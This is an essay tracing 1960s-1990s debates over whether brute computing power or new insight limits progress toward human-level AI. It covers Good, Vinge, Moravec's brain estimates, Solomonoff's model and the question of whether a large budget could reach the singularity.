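# Brute force, insight, and the claim that a large budget could reach the singularity

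## The claim and what it assumes

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for decades about what keeps computers from matching the human mind. Some think the main obstacle is a shortage of computing power. Others think nobody yet understands thinking well enough to reproduce it, and that faster computers alone would not provide that understanding. In the 1990s, a few writers in the first group concluded that a large enough budget could buy a machine that matches human intelligence. They expected that machine to design better machines, which would design better ones still, until humans could no longer predict events. This last stage is usually called the singularity.

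The disagreement continues today over "scaling", which means training much the same kind of system with more and more computing power. Both sides are arguing about human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Recent sources mostly call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

### Brute force and insight

The brute-force approach is to get intelligence by applying far more computation to simple, general methods. The insight-driven approach is to discover new principles or designs and build an intelligent machine based on them.

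Brute force comes in several forms. The most familiar is search, in which a machine tries a great many possibilities and keeps the best. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, chose its moves by examining millions of positions a second. In simulated evolution, a researcher who wants a program to steer a robot might generate a thousand random programs, keep the few that crash the robot least often, copy those with small random changes, and repeat for many generations. Brain simulation would model every neuron and connection in a particular brain on a computer and calculate from moment to moment which neurons fire. Large-scale learning produced current language models. Such a model starts as a network of random numbers, which a learning rule adjusts over a vast body of text until the network predicts the next word well.

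In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists direct programming, evolution, brain emulation and machine learning among the possible routes to AI. In direct programming, people write the whole program themselves, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. This route depends most on insight, because the programmers have to know what to write. Chalmers doubts that it will be the route that works.

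The two approaches overlap. Somebody had to invent the learning rule that trains a language model, and simulated evolution needs a way of scoring candidates that rewards intelligence. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, said in an article carried by PsyPost that massive hardware could, up to a point, substitute for deep mathematical insight. This worried him, because a brute-force project could succeed while its builders only partly understood what they were building. The two camps therefore disagree about how much remains to be discovered and how far computing power can make up for the missing discoveries.

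### Two units of computing

Forecasters in the 1990s rated computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Researchers now usually count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. MIPS measures speed, whereas the FLOP figure for an AI model is normally its training compute, the total number of operations its developers used to train it.

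We can compare the two by treating one instruction as roughly one FLOP and multiplying the speed by the running time. A machine rated at one million MIPS carries out 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the machine performs about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a year, and a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take it some 300,000 years. The conversion is crude because many instructions do no arithmetic and a modern chip can do many floating-point operations with a single instruction, so the answer may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. That is tolerable here because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much larger factors.

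### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument for runaway improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

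This definition requires intelligence well above human level, and Good relied on a guess about cost to get there from a human-level machine. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since people have an easier way of making human brains. Good replied, without offering a calculation, that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

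Good had been estimating the project's cost for some years. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1959 report in which Good imagined a machine, costing say $100 million, that was good enough to start designing its own successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed a date of 1978 and a cost, in Muehlhauser's transcription, of 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor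 of ten.

By 1965 Good's figure had grown to a hundred billion dollars, which he wrote might pay for a simulation of all the neurons in a brain at ten dollars each. He did not expect to get that much. He measured value in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world someone had put at £100 billion or more. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, but he thought funders were unlikely to put up more than a thousandth of one, and perhaps not even that until the machine already existed. Since that outlay would be a billionth of the machine's value, he reckoned that even a minute chance of success would justify it, though he allowed that the value might turn out to be negative.

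Good valued insight as well as brute force, so later writers on both sides could find support for their view in his work. Near the start of the 1965 paper, he says that designing such a machine requires more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and much of the rest is a theory of how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings. In 1962 he had credited recent progress more to better programming techniques than to better computers. Yet he also expected a very large artificial neural network to learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so that its designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning themselves.

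### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the idea of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that existing models of the future would fail at that point. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because rapid technical progress without it would bring only a glut of riches.

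He expected a runaway because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a machine running such trials at far higher speed would open a comparable gap between itself and people.

Vinge named four routes:

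- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Only the route through intelligent computers involves human-level AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Someone could therefore expect Vinge's singularity and have little interest in any project to build a thinking machine.

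He tied all the routes except the biological one to better hardware, and he based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computers, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that closes in about four years. He gave precise years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years.

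Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Participants at a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992 disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from parity. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, which might leave computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second minority or the philosophical critics of machine thought were right, the world would have very powerful computers that never wake up. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

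Vinge, who did most to spread the idea of the singularity, thought that software might well prevent it. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas on a mailing list for futurists, he joined in and ranked the outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very sudden takeoff first. Second was no singularity at all, because people would never get beyond existing software engineering and would fail to manage complexity.

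### The three links

The claim that a large budget could reach the singularity is really three claims in a chain:

1. Money buys computing.
2. Enough computing yields human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI leads to runaway improvement.

If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a buyer with a thousand times the ordinary budget can have today what ordinary buyers will have in about twenty years. This is the attraction of a crash project, a single programme with a very large dedicated budget that aims to reach a goal years early. However, the money may not come, as Good feared. The processors also have to work together on one problem, and Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need millions of units operating in parallel, as the brain does.

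The step from computing to human-level AI is the most disputed. Chalmers gives two relevant arguments. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The second is that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to emulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He finds both plausible, but notes that evolution may have needed a great deal of luck or a history too complex to repeat. The arguments support only the conclusion that human-level AI is achievable within centuries. Chalmers sided with the insight camp on what was holding it up. He thought the biggest bottleneck was software and that, as of 2010, nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also separated the question of when hardware would match the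 brain from the question of where the software would come from, but he was far more optimistic about timing and made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

Someone can accept that human-level AI is coming and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers breaks this part of the argument into two steps, from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and from there to superintelligence, which exceeds the best human minds about as far as those exceed a mouse's. The crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead shrink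 by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on indefinitely, the total improvement is about 21%, and there is no explosion.

Faster hardware could produce a different kind of runaway. Chalmers illustrates it with machines that need two years of their own working time to double computing speed. Once they run on the hardware they have designed, the next doubling takes one calendar year and the one after that six months, so the total time converges on four years (physical limits would stop the process first). In the 1998 debate, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that speed would have this effect. He observed that human progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that the huge gains in computer speed over the past century had barely changed the rate of progress. Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too weak for their contribution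 to show. Hanson's history is evidence against a simple proportion between processor speed and progress. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do a researcher's whole job, since no such machine existed in the period he described.

A perfect brain simulation would deliver human-level AI, but as Chalmers points out, simulating the same brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. It could run faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Brute force of this kind might therefore stall at human-level intelligence until somebody, perhaps the simulated researchers themselves, worked out how to improve the design.

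Much of the disagreement over hardware is also about whether computing power is necessary or sufficient for human-level AI. It is necessary if no machine will reach human level without a certain amount of it, and sufficient if a machine with that amount will get there using existing methods. Vinge came close to saying it was necessary. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain, except for a mind that ran very slowly on a weaker machine. He did not claim it was sufficient. He expected thinking machines to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, because he thought writing the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts.

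The budget claim assumes that computing power is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for intelligence. Evidence that computing power is necessary is easily mistaken for evidence that it is sufficient. If a program fails for lack of computing power, that does not show that a larger computer would have made it intelligent. A computer that matches the brain's raw power and shows no intelligence is evidence against sufficiency, but not against necessity. An intermediate position is that computing power helps people find the missing ideas, because faster machines let researchers run experiments they could not run before. On that view, money spent on hardware does buy some insight, though nobody can say in advance how much or how soon.

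## The 1990s case that computing power sets the pace

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whom Vinge had cited, made the fullest case in the 1990s that slow computers were holding AI back. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. He estimated the speed a machine would need to match the human brain and predicted that cheap computers would reach it in the 2020s.

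Moravec came to this view through robot vision. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that in 1978 he was finishing a thesis at Stanford on a mobile robot that could see. Each camera image had about a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to process every point once, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more than this every tenth of a second. He concluded that humanlike performance needed about a million times more computing power.

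John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory, thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec circulated an early version of his case, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, in 1976. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

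McCarthy also proposed a test, based on the fact that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given more time. He reckoned from Moravec's own estimates that the laboratory's machine should need only 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to process one large picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he ought to be able to demonstrate it.

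Moravec's 1998 paper suggests that speed matters mainly because it helps people find the missing ideas. Programs running at 10 MIPS could find objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour, and Moravec wrote that research careers were too short for much more elaborate experiments. Researchers have to run a program many times to find out what is wrong with it, so if each run takes two days, they can test few ideas properly.

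### The retina estimate

To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, because people understood its job well enough to program it. It contains about 100 million neurons, which detect edges and movement in the image and send the results to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Robot vision researchers had written programs that did much the same, so he could count the instructions those programs used.

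1. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, so the retina makes about a million detections per image.
2. It processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

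Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), had used a smaller multiplier. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but the ratio of their volumes is larger because retinal neurons are smaller than average. He chose 10,000 as a compromise between the two ratios, which gave 10<sup>13</sup> instructions a second. By 1998 he had switched to volume alone, and the estimate rose tenfold. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called this step "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

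He used memory to check his estimate of the brain's speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and if each stores one byte, the total is 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and his estimates for the brain have the same ratio. However, the figure of one byte per synapse was itself a guess.

100 million MIPS gives each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure applies to very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. People could write such programs for the retina because they already knew what it computes, but they did not know this for most of the brain. The estimate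 is therefore the speed a machine would need once somebody had found out, and copying the brain neuron by neuron would require much more.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI's disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990 did not count against his view, because AI researchers had hardly shared in the improvement in computers. Computing power in general grew about a hundred-thousandfold over those decades, but the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he rated as barely equal to an insect's brainpower.

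| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec attributed the pattern to money. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened the American government into supporting AI in case it suddenly succeeded. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam war, and the number of research groups grew. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the money available fell just as fast as the price of computing. Researchers used the gains to buy more and cheaper machines, until each had their own computer, which was no faster than the one their predecessors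 had shared. Moravec added that habit played a part, because many researchers still felt that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine was so cheap that nobody needed to economize further, and the speed available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec linked this rise to several successes. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS. At about 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces and robot vehicles learned to follow roads. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

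He also described how extra speed changed the way people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS the best vision programs were small and hand-crafted for efficiency. At 100 MIPS a program could weigh many hypotheses. It used more adjustable numbers than a programmer could set by hand, and learning procedures set them better. Faster machines therefore took over some of the work that had required human ingenuity.

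This history is the best evidence for Moravec's claim because it resembles an experiment. For thirty years researchers had new ideas but a fixed amount of computing power, and progress was slow. When computing power grew, progress sped up. But other things also changed in the 1990s. The speech recognizer Sphinx II, which Moravec cites, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Moravec could fairly answer that nobody could have used so much data on a 1-MIPS machine, but the record still cannot show how much of the improvement came from hardware rather than from the learning methods and recordings.

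### Chess, the field that had the power

If a lack of computing power held AI back, a field that kept its access to large computers should have advanced during the stall. Moravec pointed to chess as such a field. Chess attracted so much publicity that IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel each sponsored programs at some point, lending machines or building special ones. On the rating scale used for human players, programs rose from about 800 in 1956, which Moravec labelled infant level, to over 2700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

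Moravec credited this rise mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. He also credited a handful of good ideas found by trial and error, stored openings and endings, and careful adjustment of how programs scored a position. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chips and looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). Its builders did not claim it was intelligent, but Kasparov reported signs of a mind in its play and at times suspected that people were feeding it strategic insights. Moravec thought this difference in perspective would recur, and that the engineers who knew an advanced robot best would be the last to admit that it had a mind.

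Chess fits his account but is an imperfect comparison with the rest of AI. By his own description, its prestige attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as computers, so the field had more talent and more computing power. Chess also has exact rules and a small board, and looking further ahead reliably produces better moves.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate that the brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played at about the same level, the figures agree if Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

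Moravec found that plausible. In *The Universal Robot* he had described the kind of rational thought used in chess as a recent skill, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that people are not very good at. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain had a hundred times the computing power Moravec supposed, the efficiency would be one in 3,000, which sounds no less plausible. The check also assumes that a human player gets no more out of each unit of computing than Deep Blue's search did, but Kasparov may have used a better method.

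### Other estimates and the dates

In 1997, Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the low end of a range and calculated the high end from the brain's components. He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. He thought the true requirement might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often fire together just to make a signal detectable above the noise.

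He also saw that the low figure would be hard to reach, because it requires replacing whole groups of neurons with efficient substitutes, and in 1997 nobody knew enough about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to do that. He wrote that unless people could work out the substitutes before building a whole brain, they would get the reduction in computing power only after they had built a machine of human intelligence. As for the software, he guessed that neuroscience might need about fifteen years to discover the brain's basic principles.

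In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020. In a piece on the website Edge, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, which falls between Bostrom's two figures. He described a hundred trillion connections all working at once, which implies 200 calculations per connection per second. He acknowledged that the software was the more controversial part of the forecast.

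| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations a second) | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1989 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Supercomputers about 2010, personal computers about 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Largest supercomputers by about 2008, home computers before 2030 |
| Bostrom, low estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | Best supercomputers between 2004 and 2008 |
| Bostrom, high estimate | 10<sup>17</sup> | Best supercomputers between 2015 and 2024 |
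| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 computers about 2020 |

The brain estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but exponential growth keeps the dates within about a quarter of a century of each other. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. Kurzweil used this argument, which holds only while the doubling continues, against a critic who thought he had underestimated the brain. He reckoned that even a billionfold error would delay the date by only twenty-six years.

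These dates are for hardware, and the writers who gave them expected intelligence to come later or were unsure that it would come on schedule. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have machines as fast as the best supercomputers. In 2008 he explained that he had meant to set out one side of the case, and that he gave less than even odds to superintelligence by 2033. Moravec expected four generations of robots, starting around 2010 and lasting a decade each, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He had matched each animal's brain to the expected growth in computer speed, so his robots would not reason like people until about 2040. He warned that this schedule was probably too fast in the short run and too slow in the long run.

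### The published objections

The journal that printed Moravec's 1998 paper also published comments on it, along with his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the argument had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI, but he raised two problems.

He asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. Some AI researchers had access to powerful machines before 1990, such as the Connection Machine, a supercomputer made of thousands of small processors. If the fastest available machine set the pace, AI might never have been stuck at 1 MIPS. Moravec replied that he had spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to fit his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. Other users had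 the same trouble, he said, and the machines in AI laboratories got very little use. This is a good answer because it reconciles the existence of powerful hardware with his account of the stall. It also shows that the power a buyer pays for can be far greater than the power a program can use.

Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress that follows hardware in the example fields may therefore be no evidence about the problems those researchers chose.

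Moravec answered that McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence is unconscious, he said, and needs enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also make it faster to acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers a vast amount of computing overnight, but maintained that computing power currently set the pace. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply the data and the experiments.

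None of this answers the objection. Moravec gave a reason to think that common sense needs a lot of computing, but he gave no example of a field that was limited by knowledge and still improved when its computers did. By hoping for a robot industry, he also conceded that somebody would have to gather the knowledge by other means.

Anders Sandberg, a futurist with an interest in neural simulation, questioned Moravec's brain estimate. He wrote that the retina is flat, highly optimized and unusually regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Eugene Leitl (1997) had argued more bluntly in a mailing-list post the year before that extrapolations from the retina hold only for the retina. Sandberg based his own estimate on cortical columns, clusters of about 100 neurons that he treated as the units of thought. He counted 10<sup>8</sup> columns, each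 linked to about 1% of the others, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the brain would need 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Sandberg was also wrong to think that a count of neurons would raise Moravec's estimate. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is a hundredth to a tenth of Moravec's estimate.

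Moravec defended volume as the better guide. Evolution can use two small neurons or one large one for about the same resources, so he expected it to get the most computing out of a given volume of tissue, however many cells that took. He also rejected counting signals, because two structures can exchange the same number of signals and do very different amounts of useful work. These arguments support his method but do not show that the retina is typical. He admitted that it might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be too low or too high. If Sandberg was right about the factor of a hundred, the hardware would arrive about seven years later if computing power doubled every year, or about ten years later if it doubled every eighteen months.

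Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron might do hidden computing that Moravec had missed. Moravec had a stronger reply to this. He had compared a program with the output of the whole retina, so his figure already included any computing inside its cells. Sandberg ended with a question that mattered more than any of the numbers: "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec did not address it directly and only remarked that robots might do better with more specialized designs than neural networks.

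Włodzisław Duch, of Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, came closest to the central issue. He was surprised at the emphasis on speed, which he called only one of two necessary conditions for intelligence, the other being the right structure. Chess needed a fairly simple structure, Go a more complex one, and everyday thinking one more complex still. Nobody knew how to represent complicated knowledge or give a machine common sense, and simulations of the brain were primitive.

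Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, but by his estimate AI computers had been 100 million times weaker than the human brain. That made them about 100,000 times weaker than a mouse's brain, so he argued that it was unreasonable to blame their failures on bad programming.

The mouse example supports the claim that human-level AI needs a great deal of computing, which Duch had already granted, but it does not show that enough computing would produce the right structure. Bostrom mentioned whales and dolphins, which have much larger cortices than humans but no human-level language or abstract understanding, so a large brain is evidently not sufficient. He suspected that a fairly simple difference in wiring or motivation explained the gap, though he could not say what it was.

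Moravec drew a better argument about structure from evolution. He estimated that natural selection had found the design of the human brain in no more than 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including the failures, through small steps that were each useful in themselves. Engineers could follow a similar path, starting with insect-like robots, and could sometimes look at the biological answers. This addresses Duch's objection because it gives a way to find the structure without first having a theory of thought. But progress then depends on how many experiments engineers need and how quickly they can run them, and robots have to run many of those experiments in the physical world, where a faster processor does little to shorten them.

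## The 1990s argument for a crash project

If computing power determines how fast AI advances, whoever buys far more of it than everybody else should reach human-level AI first. Moravec's argument seems to imply this, but he opposed the idea. The few people who estimated what this would cost before 2000 gave figures from about $20 million to $100 billion.

### Solomonoff's model

The most explicit attempt to relate money to speed came from a researcher who had spent more than thirty years trying to mechanize inductive inference, the step from particular observations to general rules. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed the milestones he expected and guessed how long each would take:

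1. A general theory of problem solving, covering learning and the invention of new concepts. He allowed anything from 1 to 50 years and thought 2 to 25 much more likely.
2. A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text and use what it has read. These might take another five or ten years.
3. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in some fields, presumably mathematics, science and industry, a few years after that.
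4. A machine with about the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists, after roughly ten more years.
5. A machine with many times that capacity.

His equations cover only the last step, when somebody has already built and trained a machine that can do computer science. Training it will have been very expensive, but a copy costs little more than its hardware, because its memory can be transferred to another machine. An investor can therefore buy machine researchers, which make computing cheaper, so the next year's money buys more of them.

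Solomonoff used four quantities:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines. It starts at 1.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.
- *A* is a constant that fixes how fast researchers improve computing.

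He then made two assumptions. The community grows at a rate equal to the spending multiplied by what each dollar buys:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

The efficiency of computing grows by a percentage each year that is proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when people do all the research, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. A community twice the size would halve the price every two years.

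To combine the equations, rewrite the second as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx* and divide it by the first. This gives d*x*/d*c* = (*A*/*R*)*c*, so that *x* = 1 + (*A*/2*R*)(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1). Putting that back into the first equation produces Solomonoff's result:

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*

The community's growth rate now depends on the square of its size. When a large community doubles, it grows about four times as fast, rather than twice as fast as in ordinary exponential growth. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but here the community's size becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive spending *c*.

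To turn *R* into dollars, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his allowance for the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, after forty years they would cost about a thousandth as much, or $100 million. He measured time from that point, so spending $10 million a year corresponds to *R* = 0.1.

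| *R* | Yearly spending | Years to the infinity point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 |
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 |

Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter, which makes no practical difference. After forty years of waiting, the project would start in 2025 and, at $10 million a year, reach the infinity point around 2036.

Most of the growth comes at the end. At $10 million a year, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the equations reach infinity. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He compared it to getting a century of discoveries, from relativity to the digital computer, in a single year.

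In the model, raising the budget a hundredfold, from $1 million to $100 million a year, only cuts the wait from about twenty-two years to just under five. The smaller budget also costs far less in total, about $22 million instead of $460 million, because the price of machine researchers keeps falling during the wait.

The weakest assumption is that twice as many researchers always improve computing twice as fast. Solomonoff admitted that past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, the same equations produce steady exponential growth and no infinity. If the research needed rises, but more slowly than that, the equations still reach infinity, but later.

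In an afterthought, Solomonoff gave a reason to expect faster growth. Two scientists who communicate very well achieve far more than two who work separately, and the parts of one large machine would have complete access to each other's work. He therefore thought he had overestimated the machine size needed to match the community by a factor of at least 3 to 10, and probably much more. But he also thought he might have underestimated the price of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would partly offset the first correction.

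None of this supports the claim that money could have bought human-level AI in 1985. In Solomonoff's scheme, $100 billion would have paid for the hardware of ten thousand machine researchers that year, but nobody knew how to make one. He called the general theory the most critical bottleneck and said too few people were working on it. Commercial money was making the shortage worse, because the success of expert systems, programs built on the knowledge of human specialists, had drawn bright graduate students away from theory.

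### Villa's $40 million

The other explicit prices date from 1998 and later, and none can be attributed to anyone writing between 1990 and 1995. This may only reflect which sources are easy to find. Older examples may well exist on the discussion network Usenet or in posts from before 1996 to the Extropians mailing list, where futurists discussed such plans. A comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about the dangers of AI, describes a public copy of the list's archive, but that copy begins in 1996.

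In April 1998, David Villa put the argument directly to Moravec in the same set of published comments to which Hanson had contributed. Villa had noticed a passage in Moravec's paper about the best experimental supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec had written that they were close to human brainpower but that nobody would use them for AI. Moravec saw no reason to dedicate a $20 million machine to making one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply.

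Villa offered two reasons. One was to prove that it could be done, since serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted it, and governments spent vastly more to test theories in particle physics. The other was that the machine would be worth far more than one human. If $20 million could buy a machine close to human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might buy one beyond it. Each machine would then help make the next, a process that would "bootstrap" and lead to very cheap, very powerful minds.

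His argument is close to Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost about twice as much as a human-level one. But he took "striking distance" too literally. A $20 million machine running at 3 million MIPS has about one-thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, and doubling the budget would still leave it short by a factor of more than fifteen. At the same price per MIPS, hardware to match the brain would cost roughly $700 million.

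Moravec replied that the investment would have to be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because anyone who buys such a computer also has to keep it running and supplied with work. He did not expect anyone to pay. Atomic physics had been an obscure interest with little support until the atomic bomb made it matter to governments, and almost nobody expected anything as important from AI.

Moravec added that governments had believed in AI once before. In the 1960s they spent very large sums on automatic translation and managing nuclear war, and the Soviet Union did the same for managing its economy. He thought the gap in computing power had been too large for even that money to close. This implies that a crash project can fail completely if it starts too early, which is a useful concession from someone who thought hardware determined the pace of AI progress.

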